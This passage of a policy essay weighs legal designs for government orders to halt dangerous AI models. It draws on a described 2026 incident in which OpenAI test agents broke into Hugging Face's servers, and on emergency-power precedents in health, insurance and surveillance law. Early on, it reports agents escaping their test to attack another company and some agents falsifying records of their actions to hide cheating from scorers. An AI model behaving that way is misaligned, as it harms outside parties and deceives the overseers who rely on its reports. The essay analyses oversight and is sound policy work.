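Two days later, Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that the President's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. Most other official responses were requests for information. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). *15 states put OpenAI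 on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported that 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records by 4 August. A Senate investigation led by the Republican Josh Hawley followed in September, according to *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026).

OpenAI had begun to contain the agents before officials knew whose they were, so these events are not evidence that the government missed a halt it should have ordered. They do show how much officials depended on the companies. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the policy research institute IAPS, points out that what policymakers learn about the incident depends on voluntary disclosure.

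Even the AI Kill Switch Act might not have required OpenAI to report the incident. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that developers would have to report the listed events only when they happen outside red-teaming or other structured testing. The agents were taking a structured test. The government could argue that the test did not extend to Hugging Face's servers. That is probably the better reading, but a developer that disagreed could delay its report for longer than three officials would need to sign an order.

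### How much warning a loss of control would give

The case for tolerating a few hours of delay depends on warning time, the period between the first usable sign of danger and the moment when a halt stops helping. Nobody has measured it for a model that escapes human control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most. They also found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. Their key findings give no figures in hours or days for any of this.

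The Hugging Face incident supports two very different estimates of warning time. The longer is over six weeks, from 26 May, when agents first reached the internet, to 11 July, when they first took Hugging Face's data. Three signatories could have met every day in that time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that an internal team saw some of the early signs, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand what it meant.

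The shorter estimate starts from the moment the attack became serious. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI's staff, reports that the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator control of several clusters of servers in under 13 hours. After one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers release files, hundreds of others were using it within hours, according to an analysis by the research groups METR and Redwood Research described in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

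If officials had received complete evidence at the start of those 13 hours and the developer had needed 4.6 hours to comply, as Anthropic did in June, at most 8.4 hours would have remained for signatures. One official would answer in time in 88% of cases, all three in 68%, and at least two of the three in 96%. Agreement would then be one of the longest stages, although it would have added very little to the delay in the actual incident. The time spent on signatures will therefore matter more as monitoring improves.

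The right estimate for a legislator to use depends partly on the law's trigger. The early signs of May and June would probably not have met the FRONTIER Act's standard of imminent catastrophic risk, because the agents were then mainly looking for missing files and ways to complete their tasks. Under a law with that trigger, officials would lose most of a long warning and have only the short one. Zhang and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. They want Chinese regulators to require developers to commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a defined threshold of dangerous capability. Signatories could do much of their assessment then, weeks before they had to decide on a halt.

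Future warnings may also be harder to notice. Some of OpenAI's agents altered records of their own actions to hide their cheating from the test's scoring system, though they discussed this openly in their written reasoning. A model that hid its plans better could leave officials almost no warning, and no rule about who must agree to a halt would help much then.

### The WHO's split over mpox

The calculations assume that signatories eventually answer. In a real dispute, they may stay divided or never decide, so the delay could last indefinitely. A decision by the World Health Organization (WHO) shows how consultation can resolve such a split.

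Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern, its highest formal alert at the time. The Director-General must first consider the advice of an emergency committee of outside experts but does not have to follow it. On 23 June 2022, the committee met to discuss mpox, a viral disease then spreading in many countries that had rarely seen it. By then, the WHO had counted about 3,000 cases in 47 countries. Most members advised against a declaration, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, accepted their advice.

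The committee met again on 21 July and could not agree. Nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one. Two days later Tedros declared an emergency anyway, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support. By then, 75 countries and territories had reported more than 16,000 cases.

If the regulations had required the committee's concurrence, the nine opponents would have prevented the declaration. The regulations required only consultation, so Tedros could decide within two days of the meeting. The experts' disagreement was still public. At its next meeting, in October, the committee advised keeping the emergency in place.

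But consultation did not prevent the earlier delay. Tedros had the same legal power in June but deferred to the experts, and reported cases rose more than fivefold in the following month. An official who has to ask for advice may find it hard to reject, particularly on a technical question. A Homeland Security Secretary under the AI Kill Switch Act might similarly hesitate if the Director of National Intelligence objected to a halt.

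The comparison with AI is limited because the two decisions have different effects. A declaration lets the WHO issue recommendations that governments can ignore, while a halt order would bind a company and could cost it a lot of money. An official might therefore be more reluctant to issue a halt order against expert advice. Nobody knows, either, how many infections an earlier declaration would have prevented.

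### Terrorism insurance and the decision that never came

Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the US federal government shares insurers' losses from an attack only if the Treasury Secretary certifies it as an act of terrorism. Until 2015, certification also required the agreement of the Secretary of State and the Attorney General. The statute set no deadline for the decision, and the Treasury Secretary could not delegate it to a subordinate with more time.

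On 15 April 2013, two brothers set off bombs at the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 260. President Barack Obama called the bombing an act of terrorism the next day, but the Treasury never certified it as one, and for months insurers and their customers did not know whether it would. Certification mattered even without federal payments, because some business policies excluded losses from certified acts of terrorism. Firms with those policies could have lost cover for the bombing if they had not bought terrorism insurance.

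The evidence that the three-signature rule was to blame is poor. The Act forbids certification when insured property and casualty losses are $5 million or less, and those from the bombing appear to have been smaller. Most of the insurance claims were for medical care, which does not count toward that threshold. The Treasury Secretary may therefore never have had grounds to ask the other two officials to agree.

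In January 2015, Congress stopped requiring the Attorney General and the Secretary of State to agree before the Treasury Secretary could certify an attack. The Treasury Secretary now only has to consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. Congress also told the Treasury to study the certification process and set a timeline for it.

The Treasury certified no attacks in the 12 years under the old rule or in the ten years after it changed, a period that included the mass shootings in San Bernardino in 2015 and Orlando in 2016. The record therefore cannot show whether the veto ever blocked a certification. Large insured losses from terrorism were rare throughout, which may fully explain the lack of certifications. Still, the record suggests that removing a veto will not by itself make a reluctant official act.

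An AI law could deal with silence more directly by setting a deadline and stating what happens when it passes. Suppose all three officials must sign, but silence counts as approval after six hours. In the example above, the average wait falls from 7.3 hours to 4.9, and the share of orders that arrive in time rises from 75.0% to 81.6%. However, a signatory who never opened the file would count as having approved the order. The law could instead count silence as a refusal, which would protect the developer better but leave the model running. Neither rule helps when a signatory has read the evidence and refuses to sign.

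## Halting first and obtaining agreement afterwards

A law can avoid most of the delay by letting one official halt a model at once and requiring others to agree by a deadline. The first order is provisional, and the later agreement is called ratification. If the others refuse, the halt ends. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders also take effect at once, but they need no ratification by other officials, because the Commerce Secretary alone decides whether a final order follows.

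### Four choices in a ratification rule

The first order has to last long enough for the other officials to examine the evidence, but if the order was a mistake, each extra day adds to the harm. A deadline in hours is easier to control than one in working days, which weekends and holidays lengthen. If officials have three working days to answer, an order signed on a Friday could run until Wednesday. In Britain, one signed on the Thursday before Easter could run for a week.

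The law must also specify whether a halt ends or continues if the other officials do not respond in time. If it ends, the official who ordered it has a good reason to send out the evidence quickly, but a dangerous model can return to use because a colleague was absent. If it continues, the developer bears the losses caused by the government's delay, and officials with doubts never have to write them down.

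Refusing to confirm a halt achieves little if the official who ordered it can sign the same order again the next morning, much as the SEC used to renew its 10-day trading suspensions. But banning any new order would be dangerous, because better evidence may arrive after the refusal. The law could allow a second order only on new facts, and require two signatures so that the official whose order was refused does not decide alone whether the facts are new.

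Finally, during the halt the developer has to preserve the model's weights, the logs of what it did, and the saved state of any interrupted training run. The other officials need these to assess the danger, and the developer needs them to resume work. Deleting the weights would make a mistaken halt permanent. Because stored weights can be stolen, an order may also have to require tighter security.

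### Urgent warrants in Britain

Britain uses ratification for some of its most intrusive surveillance. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a minister who wants to intercept someone's communications normally needs prior approval from a judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge. In an urgent case, the minister can issue the warrant without this approval, and surveillance can start immediately. The minister must then inform a commissioner, who has until the end of the third working day after the warrant was issued to approve or refuse it.

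If the commissioner refuses to approve an urgent warrant, it ends and nobody can renew it. Section 25 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires any activity under way to stop as soon as possible, so far as is reasonably practicable. The commissioner can also order that material already collected be destroyed, or restrict its use. Even an approved urgent warrant expires after five working days unless the minister and a commissioner renew it.

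The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees the system. Its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) gives figures for interception and for equipment interference, which includes hacking into phones and computers.

| Targeted warrants in 2024 | Approved | Urgent | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interception | 3,058 | 264 (8.6%) | 1 |
| Equipment interference | 3,028 | 565 (18.7%) | 8 |

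These figures do not show how many of the nine refused warrants were urgent. Even if all nine were, commissioners would have refused only about 1% of urgent warrants.

One fear about such a rule is that officials will call everything urgent. The Interception of Communications Commissioner (2016) counted about 80 urgent warrants among 3,059 interception warrants, or 2.5%. IPCO reports that ministers approved 341 urgent ones in 2017, for reasons such as a threat to life within 24 hours. The urgent share has therefore risen, but the rise came before judges had any part in approving these warrants. Requests for communications data, the records of who contacted whom and when, provide better evidence of overuse. In 2024, IPCO had to work with public authorities because they were giving more and more of these requests a priority grade meant only for urgent operational needs.

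### Emergency surveillance in the United States

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally requires the government to get an order from a special court before it monitors a suspected spy or terrorist inside the United States. The court's rules require the government to submit a draft application at least seven days before it wants a decision. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance immediately, but must tell a judge at the time and apply to the court within seven days. If the court has not granted an order by then, the surveillance must stop, and the government generally cannot use the results in court.

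The surveillance therefore ends if the court does not rule in time. This power is in Title I of the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the 2026 repeal of Title VII, which covered a different kind of surveillance.

The public knows very little about how often the Attorney General uses the emergency power. The U.S. Code requires reports to Congress on the number of emergency uses and how many the court later approved or denied. In one such report, which the Department of Justice (2016) released under freedom-of-information law, the number appears to be blacked out. One recent public count covers only pen registers, which record the numbers a phone calls but not the conversations. In it, the Department of Justice (2026) reported no emergency uses in the second half of 2025.

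Public figures for the court's whole caseload vary greatly with the method of counting. The Department of Justice (2026) reported that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance and modified eight of the orders. But the government often changes or withdraws an application after judges object to the draft. If drafts are counted, the court received 257 proposals for surveillance or searches. It granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three entirely. Judges therefore changed or rejected 39% of the government's first proposals, compared with about 3% of its final applications.

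### Whether few refusals mean careful review

IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* treats the low number of refusals as a sign that authorities prepare applications carefully and commissioners review them rigorously. That may be true, but commissioners who approved applications out of habit would also refuse very few.

Corrections are better evidence than refusals of whether reviewers read what they receive. In 2024 British commissioners refused 13 applications of all kinds but asked for more information in 93 cases, most of which they approved after an explanation or a revision. IPCO's staff, who decide most requests for communications data, rejected only 65 that year but sent back 29,129, about 9% of their decisions. The most common reason for sending a request back was that the applicant had not shown it was necessary. Together with the American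 figures on drafts, these numbers suggest that reviewers do read the applications.

But these corrections mostly happen before surveillance starts. A commissioner who reviews an urgent warrant cannot improve it before it takes effect, and may find it awkward to stop an operation that is already producing results. The high rate of changes in the United States is therefore weak evidence about emergency authorisations.

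Careful judges can also approve a bad application if the applicant leaves something out. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2023) told a House subcommittee that in 2019 it had found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The court had approved all four applications. Congress responded to such failures in 2024. According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), every application must now include a certificate of accuracy and completeness, along with any known information that might clear the target.

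An AI law could require the same certificate from the official who orders a halt. Ratification might then work better than it does in surveillance, because a developer learns of a halt immediately and can send its own evidence to every signatory, while the target of a secret warrant cannot answer the government's claims. But a wrongful halt is harder to undo, because a judge can order a recording destroyed but cannot give a developer back its lost customers.

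### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ratification does little good if renewals become automatic. France declared a 12-day state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of November 2015 and kept renewing it until 2017. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes how renewal has also become routine in Israel, where parliament can extend the state of emergency every year.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergency powers harder to extend the longer they lasted. Under the plan in *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004), the President could use these powers alone for only a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend them for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%, so a smaller and smaller minority could end the emergency.

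Some critics denied that a constitution needs separate rules for emergencies. David Cole, another law professor, objected that the plan would let the government detain people for weeks without evidence against them. In *This Is Not a War*, Ackerman defended the plan as a way to avoid treating terrorism as a war, which he feared would permanently take away many of the country's basic rights.

Requiring rising majorities would probably not have ended the French emergency if only votes cast had counted. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6 and the fifth, in December 2016, by 288 to 32, both well above 80%. But the Assembly has 577 seats, so 288 deputies were just under half of its membership. The requirement might therefore have ended the emergency if absences had counted as votes against extending it.

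A more basic problem for AI halts is that Ackerman's escalator, which requires a larger majority at each renewal, suits a danger that usually fades, as the risk of a second attack may. A model that can help build a weapon is just as capable six months later, yet 21 of 100 senators could then release it by voting against renewal, so a developer would have to persuade far fewer people than at the start. In 2020 one Treasury Secretary could end emergency lending by refusing to extend it, and under Ackerman's rule a small group of legislators would gradually gain a similar power. A better rule for AI might keep the majority the same and require stronger evidence at each renewal. Officials could rely on a warning sign in the first week, but after a month they would have to show that the danger remained despite the developer's repairs.

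### Different rules for starting and stopping

American export controls make a restriction easier to impose than to remove. The Entity List names foreign companies and other bodies that need a licence to receive certain American goods. The Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decide who is on it. A majority can add a company, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. A department that loses a vote can appeal to more senior committees and eventually to the President.

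This rule stops a company from regaining access by persuading only one department, but it also lets one department keep a restriction that no longer has a purpose. If four officials each recognised an outdated restriction 90% of the time and judged independently, all four would agree to lift it in only 66% of cases. Entity List restrictions have no expiry date, so the outdated restriction would remain in the other 34%. An AI law could require unanimity to lift a halt early, so that no single Secretary could lift it in exchange for unrelated concessions, but still let the halt expire unless a majority renewed it.

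*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes an even lower threshold for starting a halt. It considers a scenario in which the US government takes over the development of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at all intellectual tasks. Any member of staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could stop a training run. A duty officer would carry out the request, and would have no contact with the model while on duty so that it could not manipulate them. The President could order a halt through the same officer.

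Longer pauses would need agreement from more senior people. The person who stopped the run might have to justify it to two internal teams within an hour. If the teams found the threat credible, the case would go to the project's board and a senior official within several more hours. Restarting the model would then require a supermajority of the board, so a divided board would leave it off. Toyota uses a similar idea in its factories, where any worker can pull a cord that stops production.

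The obvious risk is sabotage by a staff member who wants the project to fail. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that requiring senior approval after an hour limits the damage, and also considers allowing staff only to request a pause. That would protect better against sabotage but would be slower in a real emergency.

A false alarm of this kind wastes an hour of computing, but a government order to withdraw a released model may affect millions of people. The proposal therefore suits training and internal use much better than public deployment. A halt law could let one official pause training for a few days but require two to agree before withdrawing a released model.

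### A 30-day design

Suppose the Secretaries of Commerce, Homeland Security and Energy hold the halt power under these rules:

- **Hours 0 to 72.** Any one of them can restrict a model. The developer must pause its training, stop adding users, block the dangerous uses and preserve the weights and logs.
- **By hour 72.** Two of the three, including the one who acted first, must ratify a full halt. Otherwise the restriction lapses, and for 30 days nobody can restrict that model again without two signatures.
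- **Day 30.** The full halt ends unless a federal judge, with test results from a technical institute, finds that the evidence still supports it. The judge can renew it for 30 days.

With the approval rates and response times assumed earlier, officials would halt 83.0% of dangerous models in time if two of the three had to sign before any action. If one official could restrict the model first and the restriction contained the danger until the vote, the figure would rise to 91.5%.

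Across 100 proposals, 10 of them justified, the design would stop about 0.85 more emergencies in time, but it would also produce about 35 unjustified restrictions that lapsed without a full halt. The extra step is therefore worth having only if containing one more emergency matters more than avoiding about 41 mistaken restrictions of up to three days each. Officials might also approve a restriction more readily because it is temporary. If each approved 40% of unjustified restrictions instead of 20%, at least one of the three would sign in 78% of unjustified cases, up from 49%.

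The table applies the rules to three invented cases.

| Time | Real emergency | False alarm | Bad-faith order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Agents running on a model break into a power company. Homeland Security restricts the model. | A rival reports a jailbreak. Commerce restricts the model. | The Commerce Secretary restricts a critic's model on its launch day. |
| Hour 5 | The developer has complied. | The developer has complied. | The developer has complied. |
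| Hour 48 | Tests confirm the danger, and Commerce signs a full halt. | Tests show that older models can do the same. | The other two Secretaries find no good evidence. |
| Hour 72 | The full halt continues. | The restriction lapses. | The restriction lapses, unless the President persuades one of them to sign. |
| Day 30 | The developer's repair fails a test, and the judge renews the halt. | The model has been back for 27 days. | If there was a full halt, the judge refuses to renew it. |

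In a real emergency, the first restriction may be too weak. Blocking dangerous uses depends on the developer's safeguards, which may be what failed. It also has no effect on stolen copies or versions the developer has overlooked, like the one OpenAI found ten days after its alert. The restriction could lapse after 72 hours because two Secretaries could not be reached. The law could then allow one 24-hour extension if the first official recorded every attempt to contact them, much as the Federal Reserve's governors must record their attempts to reach a missing colleague.

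A halt prompted by a false alarm does harm even if it ends as intended. A restriction can also become a full shutdown in practice, as the limit on foreign nationals did in June 2026. Partners in Anthropic's security programme lost Mythos 5, which they had been using for defence, while attackers could keep using other tools. A hospital or power company that relied on a halted model could suffer more than inconvenience. The law could require developers to prepare a safe fallback for such customers, perhaps an older model.

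Pausing training would probably hurt fewer people, but it can be expensive. If a developer paid $2 an hour for each of 100,000 chips, a 72-hour pause would waste $14.4 million. The government could compensate developers for restrictions that nobody ratifies. That would spread the cost of mistakes more fairly, but it might make an official hesitate in a real emergency.

This design is weakest against an order given in bad faith. A Secretary acting alone could ruin a product launch or delay a contract bid, and a second Secretary's refusal three days later would not repair the damage. Publishing the order and the reasons for the refusal would at least make such an order politically damaging. If the President wanted the halt, a second Secretary might well sign it, and no one independent would review the case until day 30. The controls on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days, so under this design no judge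 would have reviewed them.

The developer should therefore be able to seek a 24-hour court review like Title II's as soon as two Secretaries ratify a halt. A judge deciding on day three or four would have much less evidence than on day 30. The law could therefore require at that point only that the officials had a reasonable basis for believing the model was dangerous, and leave the stricter examination for the renewal.
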